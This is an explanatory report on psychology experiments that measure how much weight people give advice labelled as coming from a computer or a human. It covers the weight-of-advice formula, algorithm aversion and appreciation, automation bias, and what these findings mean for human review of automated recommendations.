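# Do people weight a computer's advice like a human teammate's? The experiments and what they mean for human oversight

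## What does it mean to give advice a weight?

Research on advice taking examines how people change a judgment after they receive a suggestion. For most of the field's history, the suggestion came from another person. In recent decades, psychologists have also studied computer advice, meaning a suggestion that the person believes comes from a program, an algorithm or an AI system. They have asked whether people treat it differently from the same suggestion from a human. The question matters for human review, in which a person checks an automated recommendation or decision and can change it.

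Suppose a caseworker in a child protection office must decide whether a family needs a home visit. The file on her screen includes a risk score of 70 out of 100. A line under the score attributes it either to a software tool or to a colleague who read the file that morning, but the file and the score are the same in both cases. To find out whether she moves as far towards 70 when the score is attributed to the software as when it is attributed to the colleague, we need to know her own estimate of the risk before she saw the score, and we need a measure of how far she moved from it.

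### The judge-advisor design

The standard method for measuring the weight people give advice is the judge-advisor design, which goes back to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). A participant, the "judge", first answers a question alone, such as how far apart two cities are or how many calories a meal contains. The judge then sees an advisor's answer to the same question and answers again. Some experimenters pay for accuracy. However many advisors there are, the judge alone decides on the final answer and may ignore the advice.

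Three numbers come out of each trial, and the weight of advice combines them:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the judge first answers 100, the advice is 150 and the final answer is 120. The judge has moved 20 of the 50 units between the first answer and the advice, so the weight is 20/50, or 0.4. A final answer of 100 would give a weight of 0, 125 would give 0.5, and 150 would give 1. The calculation is the same when the advice is below the first answer. If the advice is 50 and the final answer is 80, the weight is −20/−50, which is also 0.4.

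Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) rearrange the formula to show where the word "weight" comes from. The final answer equals weight × advice + (1 − weight) × first answer. In the example, 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 100 = 120. In effect, the judge has averaged the two opinions, giving her own a weight of 0.6. Because the weight is a proportion, researchers can compare results from tasks measured in kilometres, calories or risk points. The measure has flaws (for example, researchers usually record a move away from the advice as 0), but nearly everything known about the size of the effect depends on it.

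Suppose the caseworker reads the file and estimates 50, then sees the advised score of 70 and settles on 58. She has moved 8 of the 20 points toward the advice, so she has given it a weight of 0.4. If she would also have settled on 58 with the other name under the score, she gives the two sources equal weight. The two offices differ only in the source label, which is what people are told about who or what produced the advice, whatever its real origin.

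### Why the first answer usually wins

People typically give advice a weight close to 0.4. Himmelstein and Budescu put the usual mean in the older experiments at 0.2 to 0.3. The largest synthesis, a meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues in *Current Psychology* (2022), found a higher overall weight of 0.39, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42. It pooled 346 average weights from 129 independent data sets, reported in 53 articles and covering 17,296 participants. The true figure may well be lower, because a plot of the data sets by size and precision was lopsided in the way one expects when studies with low weights have gone unpublished.

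Psychologists usually compare such figures with 0.5. Two people who estimate the same thing independently tend to make different errors, and averaging their estimates partly cancels those errors. If neither estimate is more accurate than the other, the judge does best to average them, which means giving the advice a weight of 0.5. People who give it a weight of only 0.39 lose some accuracy. Psychologists call this tendency to give one's own first answer more weight than its accuracy deserves egocentric discounting.

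*Context of advice*, a chapter of Jaquiery's 2021 Oxford thesis, points out that moving halfway toward the advice, a weight of 0.5, is correct only if the advice is exactly as reliable as the judge's own estimate. In experiments published in 2017, Schultze and colleagues gave participants advice from a random number generator, so any weight above 0 was too much. If the advisor is an expert, a judge who goes exactly halfway is already discounting the advice. A low weight or a weight of 0.5 therefore doesn't show by itself whether the judge is discounting egocentrically. The best weight depends on who is more often right and on whether the judge can tell. Bednarik and Schultze include this second condition when they compare averaging with other strategies in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*.

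People may hold on to their first answer because they know the reasons behind their own estimate but can't see the reasons behind the advisor's. They may also anchor on that answer and adjust too little from it, or believe that they are better judges than others. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) argue that the prior opinion itself biases how people weight whatever comes after it. None of these explanations requires the advisor to be human. In the standard experiment, people see only a number, without reasons, whether it comes from a stranger or a program. If missing reasons are what hold people back, one would expect them to discount both about equally. This is a reason to expect similar weights, but it isn't evidence that people give them.

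*Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, another chapter of the same thesis, questions whether discounting is a mistake. Jaquiery accepts that participants would earn more in the laboratory if they took more advice, but argues that they also have to live outside it, where too much trust can do them serious harm. This defence is strongest when the advisor is a person with interests of their own. It is an empirical question how far people extend the same suspicion to software, which has no interests but usually has an owner.

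### What the meta-analysis compared

Bailey and colleagues didn't test whether people weight a computer's advice differently from a person's. They counted an algorithm's estimate as advice, and their pool includes the experiments of Logg and colleagues (2019), who compared advice from an algorithm with advice from people. But none of the predictors in Bailey and colleagues' analysis separates human from computer sources. Those predictors were the judge's age, gender and confidence, the culture of the country, the payment, the type of question, the number of advisors and the quality that participants expected of the advice. In 111 of the 129 data sets, participants interacted with the advisor "via a computer", but this refers to how they communicated, and the advice could still have come from a person.

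The human advisors in the pool were mostly anonymous. Experimenters introduced them as other participants, as experts or novices, or as the average of many earlier participants, and participants met their advisors face to face in only two data sets. The figure of 0.39 therefore largely reflects how people weight advice from strangers, and it isn't a reliable estimate of the weight the caseworker would give a familiar colleague's advice.

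Participants gave advice a weight of 0.48 when they had reason to think the advisor was good, 0.37 when the advisor was described neutrally and 0.32 when they had reason to think the advisor was poor. This matters when comparing computer and human advisors, because a label such as "software" or "colleague" may suggest how good the advisor is. An experiment that changes the label can therefore change expected quality too. Bailey and colleagues also conclude that only the perceived accuracy of advice, not its actual accuracy, affects its weight. The evidence for this is weaker, since they could code actual accuracy for just 35 per cent of their average weights and left it out of the model that tested the predictors together.

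How far participants moved toward the advice also differed by type of question. Where they knew nothing particular about the advisor, they moved 0.35 of the way on questions with a definite answer, such as a distance, and 0.55 of the way on forecasts and matters of opinion. A risk score is a forecast, so the caseworker may be more movable than the overall average suggests, no matter who or what the score is attributed to.

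The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that does compare sources. People generally preferred human advice to AI advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but there was no significant difference when they only evaluated the content as bystanders. The preference for humans also weakened when the decision had little personal relevance. These results measure preference rather than weight, so they can't be compared directly with 0.39. Someone may well prefer a doctor to a program and still move the same distance towards a number whichever of them supplies it.

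### Aversion, appreciation and automation bias

Algorithm aversion means giving computer advice less weight than equivalent human advice, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more. If the caseworker gives her colleague's score a weight of 0.4 and the software's 0.25, she shows aversion. If she gives the software's score 0.55 instead, she shows appreciation, and if she gives it 0.4, she shows neither. Rebholz (2023) specifies that the human advice must be quantitatively equivalent. If the software's score is 90 and her colleague's is 60, she might weight them differently because of the numbers rather than the source.

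*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes aversion as trusting computers less than would be rational and appreciation as trusting them too much. These definitions compare trust with the accuracy of the advice, whereas the ones above are comparative in that they set one source against another. The same weights can therefore count as aversion or appreciation under one definition but not the other. Suppose the software is right far more often than the colleague, and the caseworker gives each a weight of 0.4. She shows no aversion in the comparative sense, because she treats the sources alike, but she does in the paper's sense, because the software deserves more weight. Now suppose the software is worthless and the colleague is not much better. Equal weights of 0.4 now put too much trust in both, which is appreciation in the paper's sense but not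 in the comparative sense. The rest of this report uses both terms in the comparative sense.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) also uses these terms comparatively. It describes the earlier evidence as mixed, with some experiments finding aversion, some appreciation and some neither. It concludes from more recent work, including studies of chatbots, that people's use of advice does not depend on whether the advisor is artificial or human. Experiments that found a difference count against this reading of the literature.

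Automation bias, a separate concept, means following an automated suggestion instead of checking it, including when other evidence contradicts it. The idea took shape in aviation. In one experiment, pilots received false automated alerts telling them to shut off an engine. All of them shut it off, although in interviews the same pilots insisted that they would only have reduced the power to idle. Acting on a wrong suggestion is called a commission error. In an omission error, the system fails to raise an alarm and the person, who has stopped watching, misses the problem.

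The result with the pilots involves no human advisor, so it can't show that they trusted the system more than they would have trusted a fellow pilot giving the same instruction. Aversion and appreciation require that comparison because they are differences in how people treat two sources. Automation bias can be shown without it, since it is a failure to check a single source.

A person can therefore give a computer's advice and a colleague's equal weight and still show automation bias. Suppose the caseworker's file contains a note that the score was calculated from another family's records. She forms a first impression of 50 from the summary page, sees the computer's score of 70, and moves to 68 without opening the rest of the file. Her weight is 0.9, and she would have done the same if the score had carried her colleague's name. A researcher who looked only for aversion or appreciation would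 find no difference between the sources and report no problem. But the caseworker followed an automated suggestion that she would have rejected if she had read the file.

Conversely, a reviewer who reads every page and then gives software's advice a weight of 0.2 and colleagues' advice 0.5 shows aversion but no automation bias. Even a weight of 0.9 may not reflect automation bias if the reviewer opened the file and found that it supported the score. The weight measures only how far she moved toward the advice, so researchers have to measure separately whether she checked anything first.

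### Human review as advice taking

Formally, the caseworker is a judge with an advisor, because she receives a suggestion and she alone decides whether to accept or reject it. Researchers can therefore apply several decades of experiments on advice to human review. The office doesn't need a reviewer whose weight is always 1, because she returns every recommendation unchanged, and it doesn't need the software if her weight is always 0, because she ignores what it recommends.

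One limit of the likeness is that many reviewers approve or override instead of giving a number. There is no distance to measure between "visit" and "no visit", so Bailey and colleagues left such choices out of their analysis.

The more serious mismatch is that participants in the judge-advisor design answer before seeing any advice, whereas a reviewer often sees the recommendation from the start and forms her own view only afterwards, if she forms one. The formula then has no first answer to use. A researcher can ask other reviewers to judge the same files without a score and use their average as the starting point, but that gives a figure for the group and not for any single reviewer.

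People also use advice differently depending on whether they see it before or after forming their own judgment. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) compared the two orders in five studies. Participants who saw the advice first adjusted away from it, and fewer of their estimates ended up close to it than when participants formed a judgment first.

Reviewers who see advice before making their own judgment can still be misled by it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, which reports on the same research, participants who judged first were more accurate. Bad advice influenced them less, and they did not push back against good, middle-of-the-road advice as the others did. Both groups did better than people who got no advice. A caseworker who sees 70 before she opens the file may therefore stray from a sound score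 and still give way to a bad one. The weight of 0.39 comes from people who answered first, so it may not predict how much the score will influence her. Rader and colleagues varied the order but not the source of the advice, so their result doesn't show whether she would treat the software and her colleague alike.

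## How do experiments compare a computer's advice with a person's?

Researchers comparing how people weight advice from computers and humans must decide what advice to show, which source to name and what else to tell participants. Each choice can create or hide a difference in the weight people give the two sources.

### The same advice under two labels

The cleanest comparison gives everyone identical advice and changes only the source label. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, showed them all the figure of 163 pounds and let them guess again. Some read that 163 was the average estimate of participants in an earlier experiment, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from earlier participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the figure was the average of 415 earlier guesses and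 averaging is a very simple algorithm. Participants gave the figure a weight of 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one. Since the number was the same, the gap must come from what participants inferred from the label.

Researchers often label the advice with a false source. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) told students that their advisor was a person who had ranked 7th out of 100 in an earlier experiment, but a program produced the advice by raising or lowering the student's own first answer by a percentage. This still counts as human advice because the students believed it came from a person.

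The alternative is to let a real program and real people each produce their own advice. This is closer to office life, where software and colleagues often disagree, but the two sources then give different numbers as well as having different labels. That is a problem because the weight people give advice can also depend on how far it is from their first answer. In the first experiment by Schultze and colleagues, 27 students estimated distances between European capitals and saw advice that was between 5 and 75 per cent away from their first answers. When the advice was nearest, students kept their first answer about 80 per cent of the time. The weight they gave the advice rose steeply as it moved further away and then slowly declined.

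Now suppose the software's risk scores usually fall within two or three points of the caseworker's own estimate, while her colleague's fall 20 points away. She will probably give the software less weight even if she doesn't care where a score comes from. A researcher who compared the average weight she gave each would report algorithm aversion.

### Which human?

The human advice in these experiments can be a guess from one stranger, the average of thousands of guesses or the opinion of an expert. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) asked people to count the faces in photographs of crowds and used a very large group as the human source. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) asked people to imagine investing part of their income and to choose between an algorithm and a human expert. The human source can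 also change between experiments in the same paper.

| Experiment | Computer source | Human source |
|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues, body weight | Algorithm using earlier participants' estimates | Average of earlier participants (crowd) |
| Logg and colleagues, song rankings | An algorithm | Combined forecast of 275 participants (crowd) |
| Logg and colleagues, joint or separate presentation | An algorithm | One other participant (peer) |
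| Bogert and colleagues, crowd photographs | Algorithm trained on 5,000 images | Average guess of 5,000 people (crowd) |
| Schaap and colleagues, investment | An algorithm | A financial decision-maker (expert) |

The choice of comparison can decide the result. Suppose participants give a program's advice a weight of 0.42. That weight counts as algorithm appreciation compared with the 0.37 that Bailey and colleagues found for neutrally described advisors, but as algorithm aversion compared with the 0.48 they found for advisors who sounded good.

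A crowd is a demanding comparison because large groups are often accurate on average and people respond to them more strongly than to one person, which is partly why Bogert and colleagues chose it. Logg and colleagues point out that there is no clear standard for how much weight a single expert deserves, so it is hard to interpret a finding that people follow a doctor more often than a program. Their own benchmark experiment, with 671 participants, compared advice from one randomly chosen person with advice from an algorithm based on the estimates of 314 people. Participants who knew that averages usually beat single guesses had a good reason to give the algorithm more weight. None of the human sources in the table is a teammate whom the participant knows.

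Some researchers test whether people prefer an algorithm's answer to their own, without comparing it to another person's. Bogert (2021) objects in his dissertation, *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms*, that overconfidence confounds this comparison, because people who keep their own answer may distrust algorithms or may discount everyone's advice. Logg and colleagues tested this with 403 participants and found that the preference for an algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of another participant's.

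### What participants know about accuracy

To work out how much weight advice deserves, *Context of advice* treats each opinion as having a spread of possible error, with the narrower spread deserving more weight. If the two people's errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is

best weight = judge's error variance / (judge's error variance + advisor's error variance)

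where the variance is the average squared error. If the caseworker is typically off by 20 points and the software by 10, the best weight for the software is 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8.

If an experimenter tells participants that the software and the colleague are equally accurate, the formula gives both the same weight, so it is reasonable to weight them equally. Participants who still favour one source either have a prejudice about it or don't believe what they were told. This makes the study a good test for prejudice but a poor guide to what people do when they don't know how accurate either source is, because the experimenter has removed the beliefs about accuracy that might have led them to treat the sources differently.

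When experimenters don't tell participants how accurate each source is, unequal weights are harder to interpret. Someone who gives an algorithm more weight than a crowd of strangers may do so only because they expect, perhaps correctly, that software is better at counting faces.

People who are told that a computer and a person are equally accurate can still have one legitimate reason to weight their advice differently. A colleague who trained in the same office as the caseworker may make the same mistakes she does, while the software makes different ones. The software's score would then correct more of her error.

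People may also weight the advice differently because the two advisers are described unequally. Schaap and colleagues criticise some studies for telling participants less about the algorithm's expertise or accuracy than about the human's, which favours the human. In their own experiments, they described both in the same terms, stating how much profit to expect and whether the participant kept the final say.

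Feedback changes what an experiment measures. Without it, participants can judge advice only by what they already think of programs and people. If they learn the right answer after each question, how much weight they give the advice comes to depend on the advisor's record. *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, a 2026 conference abstract by Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, combined feedback with identical advice labeled as coming from an algorithm or a human. The feedback showed that the algorithm was good but not perfect, and the researchers expected participants to be averse to it. In both of their studies, participants instead discounted the advice less when they believed it came from an algorithm than from a human. Because the advice was identical, a better record for one source can't explain the difference.

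Paying participants for accuracy gives them a reason to use good advice even if they dislike computers. Logg and colleagues entered accurate guessers in a raffle for 10 dollars, and Bogert and colleagues paid an extra 50 cents to the most accurate fifth. Participants who ignored good advice because it came from a computer would have reduced their chance of winning this money, whereas they would lose nothing in a hypothetical investment. Bailey and colleagues found that rewards for accuracy predicted how much weight people gave advice when analyzed alone, but not after accounting for the advisor's description and the type of question. They didn't examine whether payment narrows the gap between computer and human advice.

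### One label each, or both

In a between-subjects experiment, each participant sees only one source label. In a within-subjects experiment, each participant sees both, usually on different questions, though a dual-advisor design puts both sources on the same question. Showing both labels lets participants compare the sources directly. It also lets researchers compare each person's responses to the two sources, which controls for how cautious or trusting that person is. But it makes the study's purpose easier to guess, and participants who notice that only the label changes may decide that they should treat the two sources alike.

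Bogert and colleagues ran their counting task in two experiments. In the first, participants each saw only one label and gave advice on easy photographs 0.108 more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than a crowd. In the second, participants each saw both labels, and the difference was only 0.027, which was not statistically significant. On difficult photographs, the algorithm label raised the weight by a further 0.036 in the first experiment and 0.038 in the second. The second experiment had different participants, and its analysis took their skill with numbers into account, so the change of design may not explain the whole drop from 0.108 to 0.027.

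The meta-analysis *AI Aversion or Appreciation* found stronger appreciation of AI in studies where each participant saw only one adviser (between-subjects) than in studies where each saw both. Logg and colleagues found appreciation of the algorithm whether participants saw it and another participant separately or side by side. The design seems to affect how much people favor one adviser more reliably than which one they favor.

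### Asking people or watching them

Researchers can ask participants which advisor they trust or would choose, or measure how participants use numerical advice. Logg and colleagues note that people may endorse an advisor but not act on the advice, because they are attached to their first intuitions. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, compared the two measures in forecasting and found that a stated preference for human or algorithmic advice did not predict whether or how people used the advice.

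*AI Aversion or Appreciation* found that, on average, people showed stronger appreciation of computers in their attitudes than in their behaviour. The evidence therefore doesn't consistently show people expressing a dislike of computers in surveys but using their advice anyway. This average may not hold for numerical estimates, because the paper covers many kinds of decisions, including medical and personal ones.

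The choice of measure may reverse a conclusion. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, describe two lines of research on feedback. When people forecast from a set of cues, they preferred algorithmic forecasts if they got no feedback and human forecasts if they did. The pattern was the opposite when people forecast the next value in a series. But researchers had asked about preferences in the first kind of task and measured advice taking in the second, so the reversal could come from the measure instead of the task.

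### Where the weight of advice goes wrong

If the caseworker estimates 70 and the software also gives 70, the formula divides by 0 and the weight of advice is undefined. Researchers drop these trials, so the measure excludes every case of perfect agreement.

When the first answer and the advice are close, the weight can be calculated but may be absurd, and the average then depends on how researchers handle such weights. Suppose the first answer is 100, the advice is 101 and the judge's final answer is 103. Her weight is 3. If her weight on each of nine other questions is 0.4, her average over all ten is 0.66. That average falls to 0.46 if the researcher cuts the 3 down to 1, as Logg and colleagues and Schultze and colleagues would, and to 0.40 if the researcher discards any weight above 2, as Bogert and colleagues did.

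Setting negative weights to 0 can completely hide an aversion to software's advice. Suppose eight of ten participants give the software's advice a weight of 0.4 and the other two move away from it, with weights of −0.5. The average is 0.22. In a second group of ten, who receive a colleague's advice, eight give it a weight of 0.4 and two ignore it, so the average is 0.32. Setting the negative weights to 0 raises the software's average to 0.32, and the difference disappears. Bailey and colleagues warn that this practice biases the average upwards, though they consider the problem small in most studies because most final answers fall between the first answer and the advice. Schultze and colleagues put the share of weights outside the range from 0 to 1 at under 5 per cent. The practice could still matter when comparing sources, because the difference between their averages may be only a few hundredths.

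The formula varies. Bogert and colleagues print it with absolute values, which would count a move away from the advice as an equal move towards it. But they also say they excluded weights below −1, which makes sense only if they kept the signs.

A weight of 0 also doesn't prove that the advice had no effect. In the experiment on European capitals, students rarely moved towards advice close to their own answer, but such advice made them more confident. A caseworker who estimates 68, sees advice of 70 and stays at 68 may go ahead with a home visit she would otherwise have discussed with a supervisor.

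### Yes-or-no decisions

When the answer is "visit" or "no visit", researchers usually measure the switching rate, which is the share of disagreements in which the person changes her answer to match the advice. The agreement rate is the share of all final answers that match the advice, including those that matched before she saw it.

These rates can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the caseworker's first answers match the software's recommendation in 70 of 100 files, and she switches in 12 of the other 30. Her switching rate is 40 per cent and her agreement rate is 82 per cent. With a colleague, her first answers match in 50 of 100 files, and she switches in 20 of the other 50. Her switching rate is again 40 per cent, but her agreement rate is 70 per cent. The agreement rates suggest that she favours the software, although she switches in the same share of disagreements with each.

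Researchers can measure switching rates only if people give an answer before they see the advice. If a reviewer sees the recommendation from the start, researchers have to use agreement rates and compare them with the decisions of people who received no recommendation. Neither rate captures a change in confidence that leaves the answer the same. For example, advice might lower a caseworker's certainty that no visit is needed from 95 to 55 per cent without changing her decision.

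### Two steps behind one average

People who receive numerical advice first decide whether to change their answer at all. Psychologists call this activation. If they do change it, they must decide how far to move, which is integration. The average weight is the product of the two:

average weight = share who change their answer × average weight among those who change

Suppose 50 per cent of people use advice from source A and 40 per cent use advice from source B, and everyone who uses either moves 0.6 of the way towards it. The average shift is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for A and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for B. The whole gap comes from the larger number who ignored B, so it doesn't show that people trust B a little less across the board.

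Equal averages can also mislead. If 40 per cent of people use source C and move 0.75 of the way toward its advice, the average is 0.30, the same as for A, but more people ignore C and those who use it move further. Vodrahalli and colleagues made this distinction in their comparison of human and AI advice.

The second step is harder to compare because random assignment makes the people who see each label alike, but those who choose to use each source may still differ. If only the most trusting participants use B, their average movement depends as much on their trust as on B.

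Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, divide the first step into three outcomes. A person declines the advice (a weight of 0), adopts it outright (a weight of 1), or compromises and then chooses a weight in between. They reanalysed data from Logg and colleagues and traced algorithm appreciation to the first step. People were more likely to adopt advice outright when it came from an algorithm, but those who compromised did not drive the effect.

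The two ways of splitting the average can place the same effect in different steps. Suppose 40 of 100 people decline the software's advice, 20 adopt it and 40 go halfway. With a colleague's advice, 40 decline, 10 adopt and 50 go halfway. Activation is 60 per cent for both sources, so the difference appears in integration, the average weight among people who use the advice, which is 0.67 for the software and 0.58 for the colleague. In the three-outcome model, the difference appears in the first step, because more people adopt the software's advice. Readers can compare results from the two methods only after checking in which step each one counts outright adoption.

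How often people decline advice, adopt it outright or compromise depends heavily on the experiment. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis that Helmer, Ventura and colleagues presented in 2026, applied the three-outcome model to more than 100,000 responses from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common outcome overall and outright adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. Exclusion rules also affect these shares. In their first experiment, Bogert and colleagues removed 14 people who had either ignored the advice every time or adopted it every time, which is the behaviour the first step describes.

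### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

A significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if there were no true difference between the sources. In a small or noisy experiment, chance alone can produce large differences, so researchers will often find no significant difference even where a substantial one exists.

To support a claim of equal weighting, researchers need an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they set a margin, the largest difference in weight they would regard as unimportant. If the margin is 0.10, a difference that large would change a caseworker's final score by 2 points when her first estimate is 20 points from the advice. The researchers then run two one-sided tests to rule out a true difference of −0.10 or lower and one of 0.10 or higher. Both tests succeed at the 5 per cent level if the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely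 between −0.10 and 0.10.

In an invented experiment, people give the software 0.02 more weight than a colleague, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.12 to 0.16. The interval includes 0, so the researchers haven't established a difference. It also extends beyond the margin on both sides, so they haven't established equivalence. The data are compatible with a preference for the software as large as the 0.15 that Logg and colleagues found, and with a preference for the colleague of more than 0.10. The researchers need more data to establish either a difference or equivalence.

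A very large experiment can show both that people treat the two sources differently and that the difference is smaller than the margin. For example, the difference might be 0.03, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.05, when the margin is larger than 0.05.

When participants in Bogert and colleagues' second experiment saw both labels, the difference between the algorithm and the crowd on easy photographs was 0.027, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.013 to 0.067. Bogert and colleagues describe this as equal appreciation for the two. The narrow interval partly justifies that description, though the lack of significance does not. Their figures imply a 90 per cent interval from about −0.01 to 0.06, which fits inside an equivalence margin of 0.10 but not one of 0.05. They report no equivalence test, so readers have to decide which margin is reasonable.

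The investment experiment by Schaap and colleagues is weaker evidence that people treat the two equally. On a scale from 1 (definitely the human expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), 211 participants averaged 3.75, which was not significantly different from the midpoint of 4. The spread of their answers implies a 90 per cent interval from about 3.5 to 4.0. This makes a general preference for the algorithm unlikely, but doesn't rule out a preference of about half a point for the expert.

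## Which experiments found that the two get similar weight?

Much of the evidence for similar weighting comes from Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* They recruited more than 1,100 crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online, and showed them identical advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a group of anonymous human peers. When participants changed an answer, the researchers found no difference between the two sources in how far they moved it (integration). The sources did differ in how often participants changed an answer at all (activation), and which source led to more changes depended on the task.

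### The same advice on four tasks

The main experiments had 436 participants, all in the United States. Each participant did one of four 32-question tasks, judging which of two periods a painting came from, which of two American cities a photograph showed, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or whether a person described in census data earned at least 50,000 dollars a year. Participants answered on a slider that ran from "definitely" one answer to "definitely" the other, so the researchers could calculate a weight of advice even though every question had only two possible answers.

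After giving their first answer, participants saw the advisor's answer on the same slider, next to a small icon of a person or a computer. Each participant saw only one of the two icons. In both cases, the advice was based on the average answer of about 50 earlier participants. On half the questions, chosen at random, the researchers shifted that average by a fifth of the slider's width, either towards the correct answer or away from it.

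The researchers told all participants that the advisor was 80 per cent accurate. This was roughly true, as its accuracy ranged from 73.4 per cent on the census questions to 80.5 per cent on the cities questions. Participants could earn a bonus of up to 30 per cent for accuracy, and they got no feedback on their own answers or the advisor's. Participants who believed the 80 per cent figure had no reason to think that one source of advice was more accurate than the other.

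### Whether people changed their answers

Vodrahalli and colleagues counted an answer as changed if the participant moved the slider by at least the width of its knob (3.5 per cent of the slider's width). The last column of the table shows which source participants thought would do better at the task.

| Task | Answers changed, human label | Answers changed, AI label | Expected to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
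| Art periods | 46.0% | 52.3% | AI |
| Cities | 48.2% | 54.5% | AI |
| Sarcasm | 39.8% | 34.0% | Average person |
| Census income | 41.8% | 47.5% | AI |

The gaps are all about six percentage points, and the researchers report them as statistically significant. Participants responded more often to the AI on three tasks and to their peers on sarcasm. At this step, the researchers would have found algorithm appreciation if they had used only the paintings, and algorithm aversion if they had used only the Reddit comments.

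On every task, participants changed more answers for the source they thought was better at it. The same pattern held among individuals doing the same task, who often disagreed about which source was better. In a statistical model covering all four tasks, the odds that a participant changed an answer were about 28 per cent higher for each standard deviation by which they rated their advisor above the alternative. After adjustment for this belief, the label had no detectable effect of its own (coefficient 0.162, standard error 0.134).

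Participants evidently held these beliefs even though they had been told that the advice was 80 per cent accurate. They may have doubted the figure, or thought that a program and a group of people would go wrong on different questions. The experiment may also have partly caused the beliefs, because the researchers asked about them only after the last question. To check this, they asked some participants both before and after the tasks, and found no systematic change. But they didn't assign beliefs at random, so something else about the people who favoured the AI, such as their experience with software, could explain why they responded to it more.

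Further experiments give this explanation mixed support. Among 174 participants in the United Kingdom, the effect of belief was nearly as large as in the United States. Among 198 participants in Asia, it was less than half as large, and the researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero. They also repeated the art task with two new groups, telling one that the advice was 65 per cent accurate and the other 95 per cent. The estimated effect of belief was close to zero in the first group and negative in the second. These estimates are imprecise because each group had only about 100 people, but they leave open whether belief has the same influence when people hear that an advisor is very good or rather poor.

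The label also had little influence compared with what participants already thought. When the advice favoured the answer they were already leaning towards, the odds that they changed their response were about a fifth of the odds when it favoured the other answer. This is partly because a participant already at the end of the slider can't move any further in that direction. Participants who were more confident in their first answer also changed it less often. One would expect the caseworker's decision to revise her estimate to depend far more on whether the score disagrees with it than on the name printed under the score.

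### How far they moved

To compare the second step, Vodrahalli and colleagues measured the weight of advice only in answers that participants had changed. They capped weights at 5, rather than the usual 1, to include people who ended up more certain than the advisor.

They then used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions instead of averages. For each weight, such as 0.5, the test compares the share of changed answers that had that weight or less under each label. It finds the weight at which the two shares differ most and checks whether chance could easily have produced a gap that large. The gap was not statistically significant on any of the four tasks.

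This result doesn't show that people moved equally far. The researchers set the significance threshold at 1 per cent instead of the usual 5, which makes a real difference harder to detect, and they didn't run an equivalence test. Participants changed about 1,150 answers on the sarcasm task. If these were split evenly between the labels and independent of one another, the two shares would have had to differ by almost 10 percentage points at some weight for the result to be significant.

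The researchers also fitted a regression to this step, but it is weaker evidence of similar weighting than it first appears. The estimated effect of the AI label was only −0.023, with a standard error of 0.016. However, the regression measures whether participants became more certain of their first answer, not how far they moved towards the advice. If the AI label made everyone move further, it would raise their certainty when the advice agreed with them and lower it when the advice disagreed. These effects would partly cancel, so the coefficient could be close to zero even if people followed the AI further on every question.

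One result in the appendix suggests a possible difference in the second step. In the art task, when the advice was described as 80 per cent accurate, participants with the AI label ended up less certain of their first answers than participants with the human label. Those with the AI label may have adjusted their certainty more when the advice contradicted them. The coefficient was −0.082 with a standard error of 0.039, which just passes the usual 5 per cent threshold. However, nothing similar appeared in the groups told that the advice was 65 or 95 per cent accurate, and with so many coefficients, a few are likely to pass the threshold by chance.

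If participants did move equally far under both labels, the average weight depends only on how often they used the advice. On the art task, they used the AI's advice about 14 per cent more often than the peers' advice, so it would have had about 14 per cent more weight overall. On the sarcasm task, it would have had about 15 per cent less. The difference also affected accuracy. On the art task, the same advice raised accuracy by 11.8 percentage points with the AI label and 7.1 with the human label. The gains were 6.2 and 3.7 points on the cities, and 3.5 and 2.4 on the census task. On sarcasm, both groups gained 3.3 points even though participants used the peers' advice more often, perhaps because the advice was wrong on more questions there and following it helped less.

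### A reanalysis of the same data

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, replotted the crowdworkers' answers to compare their beliefs before and after advice of different strengths, separately for each label. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the advice.) The patterns looked similar across labels. The researchers call this suggestive evidence and report no statistical test.

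The plot uses the same participants, so it isn't a second experiment. It also appears to combine the four tasks, so the preference for the peers on sarcasm offsets part of the preference for the AI on the other three. Averaged over all 436 participants, the AI label raised the share of changed answers by about 3.5 percentage points. A gap that small would barely show on a plot of average beliefs, so the two curves could look similar even if people responded to the labels differently on each task.

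Kovach and colleagues also ran their own experiment, but it had no human advisor and so can't show whether people treat human and AI advice alike. They asked 377 people in the United States to look at 160 photographs of faces and estimate the probability that each person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then told them that the person was more likely over 21 or more likely under 21, and they could revise their estimate. They left it unchanged in 78.6 per cent of cases.

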